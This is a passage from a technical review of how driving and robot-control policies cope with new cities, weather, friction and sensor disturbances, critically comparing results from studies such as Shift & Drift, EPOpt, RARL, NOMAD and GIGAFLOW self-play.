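The simulator runs at 30 steps a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each decision, and even the DINO policy takes slightly longer than that. The BLIP-2 policy takes 2.4 seconds per decision, so it would give fewer than three steering commands in a 6.7-second run. Its 88.5% result must therefore depend on the simulator pausing for each command. DINO gives most of the improvement with 2.4 times the delay of the plain transformer, which a faster computer could probably make up for.

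Moving from rural to urban roads lowered performance by 31 percentage points on average, as did moving from day to night. Replacing the cars on the road with animals reduced it by 10 points, and rain reduced it by 7. Changing the season reduced it by between 10 points (summer to autumn) and 85 points (autumn to spring).

Two changes together didn't always reduce performance more than one. Switching to urban roads at night reduced it by 29 points, slightly less than either change alone, while switching from spring to summer and from day to night reduced it by 81. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes some features of a city easier to pick out after dark. Another possible reason is that the night drives took place on easier streets, since each condition comes from its own recordings. Unlike the paired routes in Fail2Drive, these tests can't separate the effect of darkness from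 the effect of the road.

The advice on what to record for training has the same problem. A transformer trained on five snowy winter drives succeeded in 98% of runs after one change to the environment, compared with 65% for one trained on five summer drives. But the two policies faced different tests, because changing one thing about a snowy day doesn't produce the same conditions as changing one thing about a summer day. Averaged over all the tests, the summer policy was slightly ahead, 52.4% to 50.9%.

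In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, increasing the number of summer training drives from 5 to 14 raised success from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points. Their headline gain of 11.8 points compares five spring drives with fourteen summer drives. Adding drives in a different condition can help more. When the BLIP-2 policy also trained on night drives, its success on urban roads by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, while its success in the original conditions fell only from 100% to 98.3%.

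### From one city to another

A new city changes many of these things at once, and sometimes the side of the road that people drive on. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based planner in one city and tested it in another with no further training, using nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. The open-loop test measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds, and how often the planned path would have hit something.

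A planner trained in Boston had an average error of 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. For a planner trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, the error rose only from 0.87 to 1.11 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.62%. Traffic in Singapore keeps left, but driving on the wrong side probably doesn't fully explain the Boston planner's failure there, since a path one lane away from the correct one would be only about 3.5 metres off.

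These planners used an image network called Swin, which had first learned to classify labelled photographs. Naeinian and colleagues also tried self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. In one such method, I-JEPA, a network learns to predict features of an image's hidden parts from its visible parts. The table gives the average errors in metres for Swin and three versions of I-JEPA.

| Image network | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
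|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, large, general photographs | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 5.60 |
| I-JEPA, small, square driving images | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| I-JEPA, small, wide driving images | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |

Naeinian and colleagues emphasise the last version because its error rose by only a fifth from Boston to Singapore, but it did badly in both cities when its planner was trained in Singapore. The version with square images had the opposite pattern. None of the four did well in both directions. The large I-JEPA network lost more performance from Singapore to Boston than from Boston to Singapore, so Boston to Singapore isn't always the harder transfer.

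The exact sizes of these effects are also uncertain. Each figure comes from a single training run. The planners learned from only about two hours of driving per city, and the test recordings last about 25 minutes per city. At that size, a collision rate of 0.32% means roughly ten samples, so a few more or fewer would greatly change the nineteenfold increase. The small I-JEPA networks were also pretrained on nuScenes images, which come from both cities, so they had probably already processed pictures of Singapore, though without any examples of how to drive there.

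Another study of the same two cities found much smaller errors. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, trained two other camera-based planners in Boston and tested them in Singapore. VAD-Tiny had an error of 1.25 metres and a collision rate of 0.43%, and SparseDrive had 0.90 metres and 0.17%. When trained and tested on both cities, VAD-Tiny had 0.91 metres and 0.39%. The two studies used different planners and differed in details of scoring, so it's hard to say why their results differ. Still, a tenfold increase in error clearly doesn't happen with every network.

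Naeinian and colleagues also trained planners in single cities from NAVSIM. They call the test closed-loop, but *DRIFT* (2026) explains that the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the tested car. A planner trained in Boston averaged 56.8 out of 100 in the other three cities, and one trained in Singapore averaged 48.9. Singapore's left-hand traffic may not be the only cause of the lower score, because Singapore also had the fewest hours of training data. Las Vegas had six times as much training data as Boston, yet the planner trained there did no better in other cities. These comparisons are rough because each average covers a different set of three cities.

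### German streets and unsteady controls

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer closed-loop test in new places, using 1,182 nuPlan scenarios converted from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. Many of these scenarios contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own recordings. None of the tested planners trained on the new cities. A separate test on Val14, the standard nuPlan runs, added random errors to the car's acceleration and steering. The table gives scores in non-reactive traffic, and its last column shows scores under the largest slowly drifting errors.

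| Planner | Kind | Val14 | New cities | Gap | Val14 with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | −48% | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | −60% | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | −60% | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | −58% | 52.9 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | −23% | 87.1 |

All but one of the planners scored within about four points of one another on Val14, but their scores differed widely in the new cities. PDM-Closed lost almost half its score. It avoided causing a collision in 89% of runs, the same as CaRL, but covered only half as much of the route as the recorded driver, while CaRL covered 83%. Diffusion Planner avoided causing a collision in only 79% of runs.

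CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed depends on the mix of cities. CaRL scored 73.5 and PDM-Closed 27.2 in Sindelfingen, which accounts for 41% of the scenarios. In Munich they were almost equal, at 57.6 and 57.0. If every city counted equally, CaRL would average about 73 and PDM-Closed about 55. Scores also depend on how the traffic behaves. PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 to 63.0 in reactive traffic.

The percentages also understate or overstate the loss by an unknown amount, because Canevaro and colleagues relaxed the scoring rules for the new cities. For example, a car could stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area without a violation, compared with 0.3 metres on Val14. They relaxed the rules because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original ones, mostly because of manoeuvres that were safe in practice. The same relaxed rules applied to all planners, so the comparison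 between them is more reliable than the comparison with their Val14 scores.

The added steering errors test whether a planner can recover when the car doesn't do quite what it commanded. In the simpler version, an independent random error joins each command. In the drifting version, the error x carries over from one step to the next:

x ← x − θxΔt + σ√Δt ε

Here Δt is the length of a step, ε is a fresh random number with mean zero and standard deviation one, and σ sets the size of the noise. The constant θ is 2 per second, so an error fades over about half a second. The drifting error's typical size settles at about σ/√(2θ), or half of σ. Independent errors are typically twice as large, at σ, but the drifting errors harmed every planner's driving more because they push the car in one direction for several steps in a row, while independent errors partly cancel each other.

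The planners trained by imitation lost the most, as the theory of compounding error would suggest, even though their training had included some artificially disturbed positions. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. CaRL had trained in a simulator with random variation in its own actions, so it had practised recovering when it went off course. That is a plausible explanation for its steadiness, but CaRL's reward also resembles the nuPlan score, and Canevaro and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. CaRL was also the only planner in the test trained by reinforcement learning, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

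### Retraining for a new city

When a policy drives badly in a new city, its maker can fine-tune it by training it further on recordings from that city. Diehl and colleagues fine-tuned their policy, DTPP, when they moved it from Boston and Pittsburgh to Singapore. DTPP uses a network to score several possible paths, then picks the one with the best score.

Their method, LoRD, adds a small correction to the network's output. If z is the network's internal description of the scene and y its original output, the new output is

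ŷ = y + BAz

where A and B are matrices learned in the new city. A first reduces z to a few numbers, and B expands them again. For 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a full matrix would have 65,536 weights, but two matrices that pass through four numbers have only 2,048. In the nuPlan tests the correction added 0.09% to the number of weights and 1.3% to the running time. Diehl and colleagues also tried mixing recordings from the old cities into the new training data, adding rewards for progress and avoiding collisions, and hiding the car's past motion in some training examples.

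The table gives open-loop errors in metres and closed-loop scores, with non-reactive traffic, from 0 to 1. The scores for the old cities are calculated from the published averages of the old and new cities.

| Training | Singapore error | Singapore score | Old cities score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in Singapore | 3.32 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.53 | 0.667 | 0.555 |
| LoRD with mixed data | 2.37 | 0.708 | 0.718 |
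| Fine-tuning with rewards and hidden history | 2.54 | 0.703 | 0.701 |
| LoRD with rewards and hidden history | 2.54 | 0.759 | 0.697 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the open-loop error in Singapore by a quarter but made the policy drive worse there. In one run, the fine-tuned policy misjudged a slow vehicle ahead and hit it from behind. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the Singapore recordings are too easy. They contain fewer road users and lower speeds, so a network can predict much of the driving by continuing the car's recent motion. This resembles the copycat problem. Hiding the car's past motion, together with the added rewards, improved the result.

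The last version was the only one in the table that did better in Singapore than the original policy. It gained about 2 points out of 100 there and lost 8 in the old cities. With reactive traffic, its Singapore score rose more, from 0.705 to 0.764, but its score in the old cities fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The closed-loop tests used only 80 scenarios for the old cities and 80 for Singapore, so small differences could be due to chance, though the drop from 0.776 to 0.555 after ordinary fine-tuning is harder to explain that way.

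A maker can avoid this loss by keeping the old weights and loading the right set for each city. That protects the driving in Boston, but the maker then has to test and maintain a separate policy for every city, and fine-tuning can still make driving worse in the new city.

### Learning from fewer local drivers

Yasarla and colleagues propose RoCA, a method meant to make a planner more robust before it moves to a new setting and easier to adapt afterwards. It stores 7,168 learned scene descriptions, each paired with a path from human driving. A statistical model called a Gaussian process compares each new scene with the stored ones, then uses the most similar to predict a path and estimate the prediction's uncertainty. During training, the planner learns to match both the human driver's path and this prediction.

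The table shows results for SparseDrive when it moved from Boston to Singapore. In the third row, the planner adapted using images from Singapore and the Gaussian process's predictions, without data on how people drove there.

| Training | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.904 m | 0.174% |
| RoCA, Boston only | 0.791 m | 0.154% |
| RoCA, Singapore images | 0.711 m | 0.132% |
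| Ordinary fine-tuning with human paths | 0.544 m | 0.114% |
| RoCA with human paths | 0.492 m | 0.096% |

The uncertainty estimate can also help to choose which recordings to use for adaptation. With 5% of the Singapore samples, RoCA's error was 0.673 metres using the samples with the highest uncertainty and 0.707 metres using a random selection. The planner's error without adaptation was 0.904 metres, so even a small amount of local data greatly reduces this error.

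These results are all open-loop, and Diehl and colleagues found in Singapore that a lower open-loop error can accompany worse driving. Yasarla and colleagues also don't report how the adapted planners perform in the original city. On two graphics processors, training the basic planner took about 24 hours, RoCA added 13, and adapting to a new city took 5 more. If the car also uses the Gaussian process while driving, SparseDrive's time per decision rises from 133 to 167 milliseconds.

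Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, adapt a driving policy to a new city using simulation instead of recordings of local driving. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy trained to imitate drivers in Boston. It builds a simulation of Singapore from a map with speed limits and typical traffic density, and fills the streets with copies of the policy. All the copies learn from the same reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training also penalises the policy for giving a low probability to actions that the original Boston policy favoured. Without this penalty, the cars learned to reach their destinations but moved less like human drivers.

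The Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore tests. After training with NOMAD, it succeeded in 87% to 94%, depending on which saved version Wang and colleagues chose. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% on average, so most of the improvement came from following the new roads. A policy trained to imitate 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore succeeded in only 55% of tests. Practice on Boston's streets alone also raised success in Singapore, but by much less, which suggests that the local map matters as well as the extra practice.

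The policy succeeded in 94% of cases and replayed human drives in 88%, but this doesn't mean that the policy drives better than people, because the simulator restricted the replays to the same limited set of movements as the policy. Each test lasted nine seconds, and in the main tests the same policy controlled every moving vehicle, so the cars may have behaved more alike than human drivers would. The claim that NOMAD needs no local driving data is slightly too strong for this experiment, because Wang and colleagues used the recordings to estimate traffic density and substituted the highest initial speeds in them for missing speed limits. A city could supply both figures without recording individual drives.

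Each NOMAD adaptation used a billion steps of simulated experience and the equivalent of 72 hours on one graphics processor. RoCA's adaptation took about 10 processor-hours on the same type of processor, so NOMAD needs more computing but avoids collecting human drives. However, RoCA adapts a planner that receives camera images, while NOMAD adapts a policy that receives exact positions. That policy couldn't drive a car without a separate perception system that also works in Singapore.

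### Missing people, artificial images and grip

A car's sensors don't record what is hidden behind other objects. Canevaro and colleagues point out that this matters once a simulated car leaves the recorded path. Suppose the original driver passed a parked van on one side, and a pedestrian stood hidden behind it. If the simulated car goes round the other side and drives through the spot where the pedestrian stood, the simulator counts no collision. Scores based on such recordings can therefore be too high, especially for a policy that often leaves the human driver's path. Drone recordings include the pedestrian but not the view from the car's cameras.

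Simulators that draw their own images can place objects anywhere, but their streets look artificial. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in the CARLA simulator is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads, and they don't claim that Fail2Drive's results carry over directly. Their argument seems fair for policies trained in CARLA, but a network trained on real streets might fail in CARLA merely because the drawn images are new to it.

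Artificial changes to real images have a similar weakness, since a darkened daytime picture lacks the headlights, reflections and glare of a real night. Yasarla and colleagues found that blurring the images raised SparseDrive's collision rate from 0.14% to 0.37%, while darkening them left it almost unchanged at 0.145%. Mallak and Maalouf found night to be one of the most harmful changes, although the two studies tested different policies and used different measures.

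None of these studies varied the road's grip. Snow in Mallak and Maalouf's recordings changes what the camera shows, and NOMAD's simulator moves each car directly to its next position without calculating tyre forces. The random steering errors in Shift & Drift are more like a loss of grip, but they average out to zero over time. On ice, steering and braking stay weaker than the policy was trained for until the car reaches a better surface.

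## Experiments on worst-case and randomised training, and their cost

In a simulator, a designer can vary the road's grip by changing one number before each practice run. The simplest way to use this is domain randomisation. At the start of each run, the computer draws the friction, mass or other properties at random from ranges that the designer has chosen. The policy then drives, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it from the rewards. If p stands for the properties drawn and J(π, p) for the expected total reward of policy π under them, training looks for the policy that maximises

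average over p of J(π, p)

The policy usually doesn't receive p, so it has to drive in a way that works well on average across the ranges.

### A drifting car

Cai, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *High-speed Autonomous Drifting with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in the CARLA simulator to drift, that is, to take bends fast with the rear tyres deliberately sliding. Before each run they drew the tyre friction from 3.0 to 4.0, on the simulator's own scale, and the mass from 1.7 to 1.9 tonnes. The table shows results on a track not used in training. The slip angle is the angle between where the car points and where it is going, so a larger one means more drifting.

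| Test vehicle | Lap time | Average distance from the reference path | Largest slip angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 3.5, 1.8 t (inside the ranges) | 143 s | 0.91 m | 26° |
| Friction 2.6, 1.6 t | 149 s | 1.22 m | 43° |
| Friction 4.4, 2.0 t | 143 s | 1.00 m | 23° |
| Friction 2.8 in front and 4.2 behind, 1.8 t | 145 s | 1.02 m | 13° |
| A lighter car, 1.2 t | 126 s | 1.00 m | 45° |
| A truck, 5.5 t | 188 s | 0.45 m | 10° |

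With less grip than in any training run, the car took only 4% longer to finish, but it strayed about a third further from the path. The truck followed its path closely but barely drifted. For comparison, a human driving the car from the first row took 142 seconds when drifting and 161 seconds when driving cautiously.

It is hard to tell how much of this robustness came from randomisation, because Cai and colleagues didn't train a policy with fixed friction and mass for comparison. The new conditions were also fairly mild. A friction of 2.6 is 13% below the lowest training value, while the icy bend in the earlier example had a quarter of the dry road's grip, which would reduce a friction of 3.5 to about 0.9. This policy would have had little chance of getting round such a bend, because it couldn't brake or reduce the throttle below 60%.

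### EPOpt: learning from the worst runs

A good average can hide failures in a few environments. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, therefore trained policies on their worst results. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N sets of physical properties at random.
2. Simulate one run of the current policy with each set.
3. Rank the runs by total reward and keep the worst fraction, ε.
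4. Update the policy using only those runs.

With ε = 1, this is domain randomisation. As ε shrinks, it approaches the robust decision problem, in which only the worst environment counts.

The main test used a simulated one-legged hopper. Policies trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass changed slightly, while a policy trained with EPOpt on masses centred on 6 kept hopping at every mass tested. Rajeswaran and colleagues then varied mass (3 to 9), ground friction (1.5 to 2.5), joint damping and joint inertia all at once.

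| Training | Average reward | Reward exceeded in 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 1,710 | 414 |
| ε = 1 (domain randomisation) | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Domain randomisation alone nearly doubled the average reward. Learning from the worst 10% then lowered the average by 5% but more than doubled the reward in the bad cases. Learning from the worst 5% instead lowered both.

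The algorithm's drawback is that it discards most of its runs. At ε = 0.1, a designer has to simulate 10,000 runs to get 1,000 to learn from. Using fewer runs per update saves little computing time if the simulator takes most of it. It also gives a noisier estimate of how to improve the policy. With 24 runs instead of 240, the error is about three times as large (√10) if both sets of runs vary equally.

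In practice the waste was smaller, because Rajeswaran and colleagues used every run for the first 100 rounds and only the worst 10% for the next 100. At 240 runs a round, the policy learned from 26,400 of the 48,000 runs. The policies trained with other values of ε also had 48,000 runs, so the better worst-case results in the table didn't require extra simulation.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

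EPOpt needs a list of the properties that may change. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this by treating any difference between training and use as an extra force. A second network, the adversary, pushes the simulated robot. It receives the reward of the robot's policy with the sign reversed, so it learns to push where the robot is weakest. Training alternates between updating the policy for some rounds with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the policy fixed.

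Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task against an adversary and 50 without one. Training used a single friction value and a single mass for each robot, such as 3.53 for the hopper and 6.36 for a two-legged runner. When tests changed both the mass and the friction of these two robots, the policies trained against an adversary collected more reward for most combinations. They also lost little in the original conditions. The best walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 without an adversary, and the best hopper scored 3,590, compared with 3,614.

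It is less clear that training with pushes can prepare a car for ice. On the icy bend from the earlier example, a car at 15 m/s falls about 2.5 m/s² short of the sideways acceleration it needs, which is like an outward push of about 3,800 newtons on a 1,500 kg car. On a dry road, the tyres have enough spare grip to resist that push if the car steers harder. A policy that learned this response would also steer harder on ice, where it doesn't help. Pinto and colleagues suggest that an adversary could also change the friction itself, which would be better practice for ice, but their experiments used forces.

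### A comparison with plain algorithms

These early results are hard to compare because they came from different tasks and test conditions. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on the same six simulated control tasks. Each task had a fixed version, a moderate version with properties drawn from a set range, and an extreme version with properties drawn from outside that range. For the hopper, friction was 0.8 in the fixed version, 0.5 to 1.1 in the moderate one, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme one.

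The study compared two plain reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, with EPOpt and RL². RL² uses a network with memory, which also receives its previous actions and rewards. The network keeps its memory between runs in the same environment, so it can learn to identify which environment it is in. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks. The results for A2C, PPO and EPOpt come from networks without memory.

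| Algorithm | Fixed | Similar environments | Different environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that plain algorithms generalise better overall than specialised ones. In the "similar environments" column, the plain algorithms trained on the moderate range, which is domain randomisation. The result therefore suggests that random variation may be enough without a more elaborate method, but it doesn't support training in a single environment.

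The comparison is also somewhat unfair to EPOpt, because in two of the three cases combined in the last column, the policy trained only on the fixed version, where EPOpt has no harder environments to select. EPOpt with PPO still did better than plain PPO in every column. Its gains came from the three tasks with continuous actions. These are more like steering than the other three tasks, in which the policy picks from a short list of actions. On the hopper, EPOpt nearly doubled PPO's 40% success rate in similar environments.

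### Adversarial changes to sensor readings

Researchers also use "adversarial training" for a method that changes the network's inputs and leaves the physics alone. For each training example, the computer searches for a small change d to the sensor reading x that makes the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network on the changed reading. The objective is to minimise

(1/n) Σ max over |d| ≤ δ of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + d))

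where f is the network, yᵢ the correct output, L the error and δ the largest change allowed to any pixel.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured how adversarial training affected a physical wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognised the hand gestures that switch following on and off. With ordinary training, its accuracy on new images was 98.4%. Training it to withstand changes of one brightness step, on a scale of 256, reduced accuracy to 92.8%. Training for two steps, a change people can't see, reduced it to 71.9%. In seven test scenarios, the ordinary network wrongly switched the robot on or off twice, as did the one-step network, while the two-step network did so 18 times.

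Another network turned laser scans into movement commands. Lechner and colleagues trained three versions that provably never drive forward when an object is within 20 centimetres, each using a broader definition than the last of which scans show an object that close.

| Safety requirement | Accuracy on new scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
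| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a requirement drove best, but the researchers could construct a scan of an object 10 centimetres ahead that made it output a command to go forward. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only when moving forward in situations close to those where the requirement forbids it. The level 3 network reached only 57% accuracy on its own training data, so it never learned the task properly. There were only seven scenarios, but whenever a less strict network failed in one, the stricter networks failed in it too.

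Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) reported in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* that newer training methods and larger networks reduced this cost only slightly. One of their three tasks was closed-loop driving in a simulator built from recordings. They trained networks on summer and winter drives, changing each pixel's brightness by up to eight steps. Under heavy adversarial training, a vision transformer and a network with 7.7 million weights left the road less often in summer and winter than a network with 440,000 weights. But none of the adversarially trained networks could cope with autumn and night. Night changes most pixels by far more than eight steps, so resistance to tiny changes does not ensure that a network can drive at night.

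### Curricula

A curriculum changes the training environments as the policy improves, usually from easy to hard. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (Ray, 2026) tested one on a car-racing game with bends and obstacles. Training starts on tracks with gentle bends and few obstacles. PPO already trains a value network, which predicts the total reward from a given situation. Ray's method uses this network to estimate how the reward would change if the upper limit on curvature or obstacles rose. If the predicted reward falls, the policy can still learn from harder tracks, so the method raises the limit. Easy tracks stay in the range, which helps the policy retain what it has learned.

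Each method trained five policies for a million simulator steps. The tests used 500 tracks drawn from the full range.

| Training tracks | Hours | Average reward | Lowest and highest of five policies | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest only | 3.83 | 540 | 306–645 | 1.85 |
| Random, full range | 3.80 | 557 | 404–621 | 1.18 |
| Fixed schedule, easy to hard | 3.73 | 617 | 495–702 | 0.39 |
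| Ray's curriculum | 4.71 | 650 | 531–710 | 0.60 |

Ray's curriculum took 24% longer than random sampling and earned 17% more reward. However, a schedule that raised the limits at a steady rate earned a similar reward, with fewer collisions and no extra time. The two rewards differed by 33 points, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 57 points with five policies each. On a simulated walking robot, Ray's method took 10.4 minutes and random sampling 10.6, so the extra time isn't inevitable.

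These policies also received the track's curvature setting and obstacle probability as inputs, which a real car would have to estimate. The car task didn't vary friction.

### Meta-learning for quick adjustment

Meta-learning looks for starting weights from which a policy can learn new conditions in a few updates. Reptile, a simple method of this kind, makes several copies of a network and trains each for a short time in a different environment. It then moves the starting weights Θ part of the way towards the average of the trained copies:

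Θ ← Θ + η × average of (Θᵢ − Θ)

where Θᵢ holds the weights of copy i and η is between 0 and 1. If a weight starts at 2.0, three copies end at 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6, and η is 0.5, the new starting value is 2.2.

Cao, Shen and Quan (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, combined Reptile with D-learning to make Reptile-D-learning. D-learning trains three networks together. The first learns a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity used in stability proofs. The second learns from data how fast this quantity changes after each action, and the third, the controller, learns to make it fall. Cao and colleagues tested Reptile-D-learning on a single-track car model, which treats the two wheels on each axle as one, and varied the car's mass, weight distribution, turning inertia and a tyre property by up to 50%.

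Reptile-D-learning followed the target path more closely than ordinary D-learning or a linear quadratic controller. When ordinary D-learning trained on the same randomised cars, its errors grew to metres. Random variation alone was enough for the plain algorithms in Packer and colleagues' work but not for ordinary D-learning, so its value seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

The tests of quick adjustment to unusual properties used a pendulum and a small drone instead of the car. After training on masses of 0.5 to 2.0, the pendulum controller adjusted to a mass of 3.0 within five rounds, and ordinary D-learning hadn't matched it after 20. When the drone's mass and inertia were raised by half, its controller needed about 10 rounds to adjust, compared with about 50 for ordinary D-learning. This drone was at the edge of the training range, because training varied the same properties by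 up to 50%, although Cao and colleagues describe it as outside the training distribution. All the tests ran in simulation, and a car that adjusts its controller's weights on the road raises the earlier problem of checking its safety after each update.

### Where training becomes difficult

Most of these methods inherently need more computing, but researchers have rarely measured the added training time. Training against an adversary takes twice as many simulated runs if both networks get equal training. Searching for the worst image change in k steps adds k passes through the network to each update, so an update with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computing. Reptile has to train every copy of the network before each update to the starting weights.

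Ray measured the 24% extra time directly, though only for one small game on one computer. Cao and colleagues report that Reptile needed at most 5 gigabytes of graphics memory, while MAML, a meta-learning method that also computes second derivatives, would need over 900. They couldn't run that comparison on their 16-gigabyte processor, so the larger figure is presumably an estimate. Ordinary design choices can add more training time than a curriculum does. When Cai and colleagues removed the slip angle from the drifting policy's inputs and reward, training on one track took 23.5 hours instead of 11.0.

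The evidence for instability in two-player training is weaker. Pinto and colleagues report that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong one can prevent the robot from ever succeeding, but they don't give a failure rate. At the adversary strength they chose, rewards varied less between hopper policies than without an adversary. Rajeswaran and colleagues likewise report unstable learning when EPOpt uses a small ε from the start, because the policy needs some good runs to learn from. They therefore began with ε = 1.

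Sensitivity to settings is better documented. When Packer and colleagues gave EPOpt with PPO a network with memory, its success rate in the fixed environments fell from 85% to 6%. Plain PPO's rate also fell, from 78% to 27%, so EPOpt accounts for only part of the problem. In Ray's car-racing task, five policies trained without a penalty on sudden curriculum changes earned average rewards from 6 to 795. The 795 was the best result of any single policy in the study, so a designer who trained only once could have overrated or underrated this setting.

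How much performance is lost to caution varies widely between methods. EPOpt lost 5% of its average reward at ε = 0.1 and 10% at ε = 0.05, while the strictest safety requirement made the robot of Lechner and colleagues useless. Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2021), in *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search*, studied a pendulum controller that learns a model of the physics in one environment and plans with it. They set a minimum noise level, σ, in the model. If changing the physical properties by an amount d shifts the next state by at most Kd, this minimum covers changes of up to σ/K. Under the largest disturbances, the median reward rose from −538 without a minimum to −420 with σ = 0.1. With σ = 0.2 it was −430, and the results varied more than twice as much as with 0.1. Too high a minimum makes the predicted motion so uncertain that the controller plans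 poorly.

The designer also has to choose the range of environments, and experiments have only partly tested this choice. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper with a fixed mass while varying friction and joint properties. The policy worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when training also varied mass. They also used data from the new environment to correct a badly chosen range. After each run there, their method gave more weight to the masses and frictions that best explained the motion, then retrained the policy in the simulator. The hopper could move without falling after five runs and had a good policy after eleven, while learning from scratch in the new environment would take more than 20,000 runs.

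A car would have to make those first few runs on the real icy road, with a policy trained for the wrong conditions. The hopper's new environment was a simulation that differed only in mass and friction, so some setting of the simulator could match it exactly. The number of settings to search also grows quickly with the number of unknown properties. With ten candidate values for each, two properties give 100 combinations and six give a million.

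## Experiments on training in very many simulated environments

A designer can make the training environments as varied as the available computing allows, instead of searching for the worst one. This is domain randomisation on a much larger scale. Training still maximises an average, but over so many streets, vehicles and drivers that many dangerous situations are included. For traffic, much of this variety comes from self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles.

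### How self-play driving works

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe GIGAFLOW, a self-play system that learns without any human driving data. Its simulator is object-level, which means that it keeps track of the road map and each road user's size, position and speed but draws no images. This makes it fast enough to run 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. Training repeats five steps:

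1. The simulator picks one of eight road maps, stretches, skews or mirrors it at random, and places road users on it with random destinations.
2. It gives each road user a random size, random responses to throttle and steering, and random reward weights.
3. One neural network computes an action for every road user from that user's own observations.
4. The simulator moves the road users, checks for collisions and works out each one's reward.
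5. The PPO algorithm updates the network from the road users' experience.

Each action sets how fast the forward and sideways accelerations change. For the forward acceleration a, the simulator computes

a ← a + C × j × Δt

where j is the chosen rate of change, Δt is 0.3 seconds, and C is the vehicle's random throttle response, between 0.8 and 1.25. With j = 4 m/s³, the acceleration rises by 0.96 m/s² in the least responsive vehicle and by 1.5 m/s² in the most responsive. The policy receives its own vehicle's C as an input, whereas a real car would have to estimate it.

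The reward combines a bonus for reaching destinations with penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh movements. The weights on these terms vary between simulated drivers, so some are cautious, others often run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy has access to its own reward weights but not those of the drivers around it, so it has no advance information about which ones are reckless. Up to 5% of road users also occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random. These drivers create danger, but unlike the adversary in worst-case training, they aren't designed to target the policy's weaknesses.

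As the policy improves, most of the simulated driving becomes routine and contributes little to training. GIGAFLOW therefore discards any step whose result was close to its value network's prediction, which removes about 80% of the steps. This raised the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. GIGAFLOW keeps the steps that turned out much better or much worse than predicted, whereas EPOpt kept the runs with the lowest rewards.

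### GIGAFLOW's results

The simulator produces 42 years of driving experience an hour. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. Some skills appeared late. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. Vehicles from the left lane still couldn't merge reliably after about 3 million kilometres of training, but all of them could after 90 million.

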